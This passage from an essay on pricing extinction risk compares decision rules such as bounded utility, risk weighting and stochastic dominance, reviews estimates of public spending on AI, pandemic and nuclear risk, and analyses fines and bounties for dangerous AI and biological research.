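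Barrett objects that nobody can be sure how close the world already is to the upper bound on value, since that depends on everything else of value in it. He imagines someone who is almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people but sees a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of being alone. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the 10 billion people exist, and the other adds a single life if they don't. If 10 billion lives are already close enough to the bound, bounded utility favors the second option, which offers a tiny chance of a tiny gain. Still, as Barrett acknowledges, bounded utility can avoid the cycles in which people pay to undo their own choices, which gives it an advantage over ignoring small probabilities.

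### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory around this attitude in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. With two outcomes,

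value = worst + r(chance of the better one) × (better − worst)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of something better a weight of 25%.

For a one-in-a-million extinction risk, the chance of the better outcome is 0.999999, and its square is about 0.999998. The weight on losing everyone doubles from one in a million to two in a million, so caution raises the value of removing the risk to $164 billion.

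The result reverses if humanity is nearly certain to die out. If a programme raised the chance of survival from zero to one in a million, that chance would get a weight of one in a trillion, so the programme would be worth only $82,000. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, reducing it by one in a million is worth about $137 billion.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that caution can even count against preventing extinction, because survival might lead to something worse. Suppose extinction scores 0. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a vast and miserable future (−100), a 70% chance of an ordinary one (+1) and a 20% chance of a vast and happy one (+100). The expected value of survival is +10.7. With r(p) = p², the calculation is

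−100 + 0.9² × 101 + 0.2² × 99 = −14.2

so certain extinction beats certain survival. A one-in-a-million change works the same way, and removing the risk lowers the score. These odds are invented, and the result depends on them: without the miserable future, the same cautious person wants to prevent extinction. The argument also needs most of the value to lie in the far future. It has little force for a budget-holder who counts only the deaths of people now alive.

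The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns long series of choices. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across a whole series, and should make each choice accordingly. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online essay, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Over 1,000 independent choices, always picking the second charity would save about 10,000 people on average, and would have a 99.95% chance of saving more people than always picking the first.

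This averaging works less well for extinction. A thousand separate attempts to prevent it, each with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, have a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing, and no further attempts could follow an extinction. Buchak's defenders can therefore accept Zhao's reasoning for ordinary public spending and still hold that extinction calls for caution.

### Lives elsewhere in the universe

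*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) builds a theory from stochastic dominance alone. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. The theory's only rule is to reject dominated options. This rule seems far too weak to price anything, since removing a small extinction risk doesn't dominate saving one person for certain. The second option is much more likely to save at least one life.

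As in Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt, the rule becomes stronger once people admit how little they know about the rest of the universe. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of costing one. For any number x, winning raises the total number of good lives to at least x if it would otherwise have fallen short by up to two. Losing lowers the total below x if it would otherwise have exceeded x by less than one. When the uncertainty about the total is wide and smooth, the first situation is about twice as likely as the second. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching at least x, whatever x is, and even a very cautious person should take it.

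Economists have found the same effect with money. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) describes an even bet to win $12 or lose $10. Taking the bet can dominate refusing it for someone whose wealth is already uncertain, with a standard deviation of about $3,500. House prices or the risk of unemployment could easily cause that much uncertainty. People often turn such bets down anyway. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) concludes that no theory that respects dominance and takes account of background risk can justify this.

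Large prizes with small probabilities are different. In one of Tarsney's examples, a person is 95% confident that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. They can choose an option with a 50% chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving several.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected value favours it if p is above | Dominance requires it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
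| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

For the larger prize, dominance requires a probability 12 times as high as expected value does.

The same kind of curve, a Laplace distribution, gives a price for removing a one-in-a-million extinction risk. The price depends on the width of the uncertainty, meaning the range that covers its middle half. If b is that width divided by 1.39, anyone who respects dominance must be willing to give up about

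p × b × (1 − e^(−8.2 billion/b))

certain lives to remove a risk p. A similar formula gives the most they may give up. At $10 million a life:

| Width of the uncertainty | Least they must pay | Most they may pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | $7.2 billion | $600 trillion |
| 10 billion lives | $49 billion | $153 billion |
| 1 trillion lives | $81.5 billion | $82.5 billion |

With a width of a trillion lives, dominance almost requires accepting $82 billion. Buchak's theory also satisfies dominance, so it gives $164 billion only if the calculation leaves out the rest of the universe. Tarsney thinks the width is at least a billion lives and probably far more, because nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it.

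Counting future people has a limited effect under this rule. With a width of 10 billion lives, nobody has to pay more than $72 billion to remove the one-in-a-million risk, even if 10²⁹ future lives depend on it. A person who meets Pascal's mugger may still pay him, but beyond a certain point a bigger promise doesn't oblige them to pay more.

The objection is that distant aliens seem irrelevant to a national budget. A finance ministry that counts only its own citizens may have much less background uncertainty, in which case dominance would constrain it much less. Tarsney replies that the case for dominance is stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. If dominance requires taking some long shots, he regards that as a discovery about what people should do. His reply is persuasive for someone who wants to do the most good in the universe as a whole, but most public bodies don't define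 their job that way.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett argues that ignoring tiny probabilities is still the best option, because the arguments for fanaticism either fail or apply equally to fanatics. He calls any theory that rejects fanaticism moderate.

In the devil's series of ticket trades, a moderate has to refuse some trade, and any stopping point looks arbitrary. Barrett answers that "negligible" is vague, like "heap". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, no 0.1% cut seems to make a probability negligible, although 1 in 10¹⁸ surely is. A large enough prize can make up for a small cut in probability as long as the probabilities before and after the cut are both clearly big enough to matter.

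This explains why an exact threshold such as 1 in 144,768 sounds silly, but it helps much less with a one-in-a-million risk, because Barrett doesn't say where the vague region lies. His view is therefore compatible with paying the full $82 billion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also defends ignoring small probabilities, but it considers even 1 in 100,000 implausibly high as a threshold and still supports large-scale spending on extinction risks.

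The rule Barrett favours, difference-making discounting, also conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose the world will have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 good lives, each with a 20% chance. A donor can add one life for certain, or add 1,000 lives in the case where there would have been none. The totals are:

| Each column has a 20% chance | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the donor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
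| One life for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options give the same chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. In the remaining 20% of cases, the long shot gives 1,000 lives and the sure option gives 5. If the threshold is above 20%, which is unrealistically high, difference-making discounting still picks the sure option. Barrett accepts this because he thinks choices should depend only on what they change. Tarsney instead keeps dominance and lets distant lives matter.

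Discounting can also make people pay for one option and then pay again to switch. In another of Barrett's examples, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners, and otherwise both are losers. If they are winners, the safe box holds $1,000 and the risky box has an even chance of holding $1 million. If they are losers, the safe box holds $10 and the risky box $20. Someone who ignores the 5% chance of $1 million values the safe box at $109 and the risky one at $20, so they pay extra for the safe box. Once they learn whether the boxes are winners, they prefer the risky box either way and pay again to switch.

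Barrett replies that people who maximise expected value can lose even more. Offered Russell's two St Petersburg games, they will pay a little to play the one with larger prizes. They will then pay any finite amount to swap its result for a play of the other game, which they could have had for nothing.

The comparison is fair for theories that allow unlimited prizes. It doesn't apply to the $82 billion figure, because 8.2 billion lives are a finite stake and no St Petersburg game arises. The box example, by contrast, needs only ordinary sums of money. So for decisions about people now alive, discounting leads to inconsistencies that expected value avoids. Barrett's case is stronger against estimates that depend on 10²⁹ future people or on infinite value.

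Tarsney (2026) has since moved to a position between the two camps. He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite. On that view, two governments could put different prices on the same one-in-a-million risk and both be rational.

### What each rule puts on three risks

The table uses a value of $10 million per life and counts only people alive now. Only the rules with a probability threshold can give a small risk zero weight. The others multiply the expected value by about the same factor at every probability.

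| Rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $82 trillion | $82 billion | $82 |
| Difference-making discounting, Buffon's threshold | $82 trillion | $0 | $0 |
| Difference-making discounting, Monton's threshold | $82 trillion | $82 billion | $82 |
| Tail discounting, Buffon's threshold, with a 1-in-100 risk from other causes | $82 trillion | $82 billion | $82 |
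| Barrett's vague threshold | $82 trillion | No definite answer | Probably $0 |
| Bounded utility, levelling off around 1 billion deaths | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | $164 trillion | $164 billion | $164 |
| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty 10 billion lives wide | $49 trillion to $153 trillion | $49 billion to $153 billion | $49 to $153 |

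## Using the figure to set public spending

How much a government should spend on reducing a risk depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so the larger risk isn't always the better one to spend on. Suppose $1 billion would lower a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. That would prevent $820 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. Using the same $1 billion to halve a one-in-a-million risk would prevent $41 billion of expected harm.

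At $10 million a life, spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 82 million. If the US government counts only American lives, the same spending must lower the chance by about 1 in 3.4 million. The cheapest measures usually come first, so spending should stop when the next billion would no longer break even.

### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so the term covers disasters that humanity survives as well as extinction.

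Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade at a constant rate. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The 1% figure may be somewhat too high, because Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics cover any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and people could survive some of those outcomes.

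The measures cost $319.6 billion over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
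| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |

They assume that the package lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. With a 7% discount rate, the benefit comes to

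$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost by $246 billion. About 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. Those years are worth $517 billion, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the next generation were given no weight.

Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. The benefit is $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

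### The tenth of a percentage point

The weak input is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, and call this a low bar. But the thought experiment only restates the assumption, without evidence about what the vaccines, sensors or treaties would achieve. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space.

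The next table keeps their other cautious assumptions and varies the cut.

| Cut in the decade's risk | Share of the 1.85% risk removed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.5% | $65 billion |
| 0.062 points | 3.4% | $400 billion |
| 0.1 points | 5.4% | $646 billion |
| 0.5 points | 27% | $3.2 trillion |

The $400 billion package has to remove about a thirtieth of the risk to break even. That sounds achievable, but the fraction depends on the risk being 1.85%. If the true risk is a tenth of that, the package has to remove a third of it. People who doubt Ord's estimates therefore have a reason to doubt the 0.1 points too.

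Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which make up 94% of the itemised cost. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the chance is roughly 1% a year. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, without counting any protection against something worse, and the measures cost about $30 billion. The analyst still has to believe that they would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but can base the starting risk on history.

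That leaves $20 billion for nuclear weapons and AI. On the same cautious assumptions, this spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 32,000, a much easier target than 1 in 1,000. Separating the items also makes bad measures easier to spot, because a package can pass as a whole even if its most expensive part achieves nothing.

The result also depends on how the government values health. Some US analysts judge medical treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 or $100,000 for each year of healthy life. At $100,000, a 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion and the package barely passes. At $50,000, the cut is worth $206 billion and the package fails, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass. They argue that neither threshold has a principled basis.

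### Why counting future people overshoots

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, usually argue for spending to reduce extinction risk by pointing to all the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much for a government to use it. If we take Newberry's figure of 10²⁹ future people and value each life at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth about 8,000 years of world output, so almost any sacrifice by people now alive would pass a cost-benefit test.

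Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it based its policy on the longtermist argument. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would remove a government that tried, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument.

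The figure implies excessive spending because it counts astronomical numbers of future people. If a government counts only the 55 billion further births expected at Ord's estimate of the risk, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth about $630 billion, which wouldn't justify abolishing pensions. A government could therefore give some weight to later generations without accepting such extreme spending.

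The objection also concerns what a democracy will accept, and a longtermist can reply that voters may be wrong. Shulman and Thornley's answer is partly practical, since they expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, at a cost that people would tolerate. This depends on the cheaper measures achieving most of the reduction, which is as hard to verify as the 0.1 points. For projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, they suggest persuading the public to want them, because a project can pass the cost-benefit test if people are willing to pay for it.

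They also warn against counting all future lives when working out a project's cost per life saved, then comparing the result with the government's usual limit on spending per life. That limit reflects what living people will pay for their own safety. A government that counted future lives and approved every project below the limit would soon be spending far more than most of its citizens would accept.

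### Jones's share of GDP

Jones asks what share of its income a country should spend on making AI safer, counting only people now alive. In his model, a person gives up some consumption to lower a one-time risk of extinction. The best share, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, as in Parson's correction to Posner's inverse method, and the value of life is in years of consumption. An American life at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low estimate, the right-hand side is

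0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

In his full model, the 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That level is far above 1.8% of GDP because the effectiveness of spending at that level is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

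| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. The best spending was zero in 33% of them. This happens when

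effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is the value of removing all of it, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the country should spend nothing.

The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. In January 2026, Stanford GSB repeated the average of just over 8% and put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

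These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of $10 million per life used to calculate them. The table compares costs and benefits for one American, using output of $85,000 a year per person.

| Spending | Cost per person | Cut in risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's GDP | $85,000 | 0.25 points | $25,000 |
| 15.8% of GDP for ten years | $134,000 | 0.33 points | $33,000 |

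The recommended programme costs about four times what it is worth, seemingly because the equations in the March 2025 version count ten years of spending towards lowering the risk but only one year's lost consumption as a cost. Counting all ten years cancels the factor of ten in Jones's rule, which then gives 0.3 at the baseline, so the best level of spending there would be zero. It would probably fall to zero in most of the simulated cases too. The rough calculation would still justify spending, but only a tenth as much, which is $1,000 per American in total, or about $34 billion a year for ten years.

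Larger budgets can still pass a cost-benefit test if the spending reduces the risk more, or if the analysis counts more people. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. If only Americans are counted, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points, but on Jones's baseline it would lower the risk by only about 0.03. If the US government counted everyone in the world at the income-adjusted $1.8 million a life, that smaller reduction would be worth about $5 trillion, more than the programme's cost.

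Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is over 20 times as much per dollar as Jones's baseline, although their package covers three dangers and his covers one. Research on how much particular safety measures reduce the risk would therefore improve these budgets more than another estimate of the value of a life.

During COVID-19, the United States lost about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could make sense for AI. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, and 4% of GDP is $3,400 per person, so the sacrifice was worthwhile if it removed at least a ninth of the risk. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount.

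Using a second model, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even at the very low probabilities they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes AI completely safe. The 10% is a willingness to pay for guaranteed safety, which nobody can currently provide, so it can't be used to set the budget for research that might fail.

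*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If such an AI might have reasons to leave people alone, the risk in the formula should be lower.

### The dismal theorem

Some hazards can do damage of almost any size, and the rarest outcomes may matter more than all the others combined. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He proved that under certain conditions the expected loss has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

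A simplified version uses the wellbeing formula from the model of lifetime wealth, with consumption in place of wealth. Wellbeing is −1 today and −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a loss of 9. The table shows two fat-tailed distributions. In the first, each tenfold fall in consumption is 10 times less likely than the one before, and in the second it is 100 times less likely.

| Consumption left | Loss of wellbeing | Chance (first) | Expected loss (first) | Chance (second) | Expected loss (second) |
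|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| All worse cases | – | – | No limit | – | 0.0001 |

In the first distribution, each step adds about 0.1, so the total grows without limit. People who followed the formula would give up nearly everything they had to escape such a gamble. In the second, the total settles at about 0.1.

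Weitzman expected fat tails because data about extremes are scarce. Even if the true distribution is a normal curve, whose tails are thin, scientists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as the normal curve's. From 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from warming soils, Weitzman guessed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

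To get a finite answer, he caps the loss by setting a floor under consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. The floor is 1% of present consumption if that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. In the first distribution above, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the expected loss from 0.2 to 0.3, and the difference would be greater with a fatter tail. According to the theorem, the amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as this VSL-like value rises.

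The $82 billion figure is already capped, because a disaster cannot kill more people than are alive, however fat the tail. The theorem becomes a problem again when an analyst removes the cap, for instance by counting an unlimited number of future people.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the Yale economist William Nordhaus objects to the conditions behind the theorem. He imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death.

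Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail isn't enough by itself, as the second distribution in the table illustrates. In his version, the theorem holds only if people's risk aversion exceeds one plus a number that measures how quickly the tail thins out. He estimated that number from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of observations, but the tail thinned out fairly quickly. The number was about 3, so the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than economists normally observe.

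This evidence is weaker than it looks. For the very worst falls, his estimate was 2.4, which lowers the requirement to 3.4. Economists who study finance and growth commonly use values between 2 and 5. The data also come from countries that could trade with and receive aid from a functioning outside world, so they provide little evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

His most useful point for setting a budget is that the theorem doesn't model the effects of any policy, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show that spending would reduce it. If some asteroids are too large for anyone to deflect, the loss from them is the same whatever the government does, and it shouldn't affect the choice between budgets.

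Nordhaus suggests a test using earthquakes. A planner works out how far from a fault line people must build, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. The planner then repeats the calculation with thousand-year and ten-thousand-year earthquakes. If the distance soon stops changing, the extreme tail doesn't matter much. If it keeps growing, the planner has to find out more about the tail or choose a cap openly. The same test works for an extinction budget, where the analyst can add ever less likely disasters and see whether the recommended spending levels off.

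Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus accepted that rare extremes can sometimes dominate a decision, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this happens.

### Several disasters and one budget

Even when an analyst has a reliable cost and benefit for preventing each disaster, approving every project whose benefit exceeds its cost can be a mistake. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two disasters that will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. If the other disaster is not prevented, preventing either one is worth a sacrifice of up to 40%, so both projects pass.

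The table adds up wellbeing at the two dates, using the same formula as before.

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing exactly one of the two threats is best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so a further 35% cut hurts them more. The first project also removes one of the threats that made the second valuable. If society has already paid as much as the first project is worth, the second is worth only 33% of what remains, less than the 35% it costs.

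Choosing the best project first and then the next best can still lead to the wrong plan. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing one large disaster is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society can prevent only one disaster, it should prevent the large one, but the best plan overall is to prevent only the two smaller ones. The only fully reliable method is to compare every combination, and with ten disasters there are 1,024.

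The same problem arises with many small projects. Suppose preventing each of many disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Under the wellbeing formula used here, society should prevent about 17 of them, however many there are. An earlier version, Martin and Pindyck (2014), explains why there must be some limit: paying to prevent all of them would reduce consumption almost to zero.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the method to rough estimates for seven real threats, including a pandemic, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods. Preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own. With a risk aversion of 2, society should prevent all but climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The choice changes because climate catastrophe is rarer but far more severe, and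 greater risk aversion gives more weight to severity. Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are speculative.

The ordinary test works well when the projects together take only a small share of income. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP, so approving it barely changes the case for anything else. A government that spent 15.8% of GDP on AI safety would have to reconsider its pandemic and asteroid programmes, because its citizens would have much less income left to give up.

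## Setting a fine equal to the expected harm

A legislature that wants developers to pay for the risks they create has to turn the expected harm into a penalty. Economists have a standard formula for this:

fine = harm ÷ chance of being caught

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credits Gary Becker with reviving the subject in 1968. Suppose a factory can dump waste that does $1 million of damage, and inspectors catch one dumper in four. With a fine of $4 million, the factory expects to pay $1 million each time it dumps, so it will dump only when the saving is greater than the damage.

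The fine is meant to make the offender weigh the harm against the benefit, not to stop the act altogether. The government needs to know only how much damage the waste does, because the factory already knows what it saves. Becker adds the cost of catching offenders to the harm, since offenders cause that cost too, but this makes little difference to a fine in the billions.

A government can fine either the dangerous act or the accident that follows. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. In theory, a $1 million fine for every owner of such a tank deters as well as a $10 million fine for each owner whose tank ruptures. The smaller fine is easier to pay, but a court can often measure actual damage more easily than a probability. Nobody would be left to collect a fine after an extinction, so the government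 has to fine the act, which requires estimating the probability first.

### Fines, insurers and bounty hunters

Robin Hanson's blog post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on Overcoming Bias, sets out the fine-insured bounty, a scheme that would enforce nearly all criminal law with fines. Bounty hunters would gather evidence, persuade a court and collect a cash reward. Everyone would carry at least a few million dollars of insurance to pay their fines, and each insurer and client could agree on whatever monitoring or restrictions kept the premium down. In a later post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson adds enforcement costs to the standard formula.

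Extinction Bounties proposes the scheme only for technologies that could end civilisation. The two examples of finable acts in its two-minute summary are training a new frontier AI model and trying to develop a "superbug" in a laboratory. Anyone in the world could supply the evidence, and the convicted person would pay the bounty hunter directly. The site describes the full scheme as too powerful for everyday offences, where people want some discretion and the occasional warning.

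With a 10% chance of detection, the formula gives this fine for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction:

$82 billion ÷ 0.1 = $820 billion

A fine that large causes problems even if someone can pay it. If the bounty hunter keeps all of it, far too many people will become bounty hunters, which Polinsky and Shavell compare to overfishing. Hanson expects competition to raise the hunters' costs to about the size of the bounty.

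Paying the hunter less than the full fine creates a different problem, because the offender's insurer can then pay the hunter to keep quiet. If the fine is $820 billion and the bounty $1 billion, a $10 billion payment leaves both better off. For fines more than about three times the bounty, Overcoming Bias suggests banning such deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But then a hunter who learns that someone is about to commit an offence can't sell the insurer a warning, and earns nothing unless the offence goes ahead. That may be tolerable for burglary, but with an extinction risk the hunter would be waiting for someone to endanger the world before reporting them.

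### When the fine is larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that liability can deter too little when offenders can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if it isn't worth the risk, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

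For a company worth $500 billion, the fine reaches that limit at a risk of about six in a million, even if the company is certain to be caught:

$500 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × $10 million) ≈ 6 in a million

The table shows what the company would expect to pay at different levels of risk. The last column assumes a 10% chance of detection and a fine of ten times the expected harm, capped at the company's value.

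| Risk of extinction | Expected harm | Expected payment, certain detection | Expected payment, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in a million | $82 billion | $82 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $820 billion | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | $500 billion | $50 billion |

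If a company cut a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction to 1 in 100,000, it would reduce expected harm by about $81 trillion. But its fines would not fall, so it would have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on the improvement.

Economists would say that the fine has lost its marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement a higher penalty gives against doing something worse. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observes that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. A $500 billion fine would still discourage many companies from starting dangerous work, because few projects are worth losing the whole company. But once a company has decided to go ahead, the fine has no effect on how dangerous the work is.

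The real limit is probably below $500 billion, because much of an AI company's market value comes from profits that investors expect its technology to earn, and a conviction would wipe out a good part of that value. Better detection helps only with the smaller risks. If the chance of catching the company were at least 16.4%, the fine for a one-in-a-million risk would be at most $500 billion. For a one-in-100,000 risk, the fine would exceed $500 billion even if detection were certain.

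A fine that depends on fault works better. Suppose safety measures costing $10 billion would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million. With the standard formula and 10% detection, the company expects to pay $50 billion whether or not it takes the measures, so it doesn't take them. If the law fines only companies that skip the measures, the company can spend $10 billion to avoid an expected fine of $50 billion. Shavell shows that a fault rule can produce proper care from companies that couldn't pay for the full harm. But someone has to decide in advance which measures are good enough. A company that complies also pays nothing for the remaining one-in-a-million risk, which leaves everybody else to bear $82 billion of expected harm, so too many companies may enter the business.

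Extinction Bounties relies on insurance to make companies pay, and claims that insurers would guarantee collection even from rich laboratories and governments. It leaves open whether the insurance should be compulsory, and suggests that conscientious engineers would probably buy it anyway. Shavell's model gives a reason to doubt they would. If a company worth $500 billion insured itself against an $820 billion fine, 39% of its premium would cover money it could never have paid. With a fine of $82 trillion, the share would be over 99%. Compulsory insurance would remove the choice, but the insurer would still need enough money to pay the fine.

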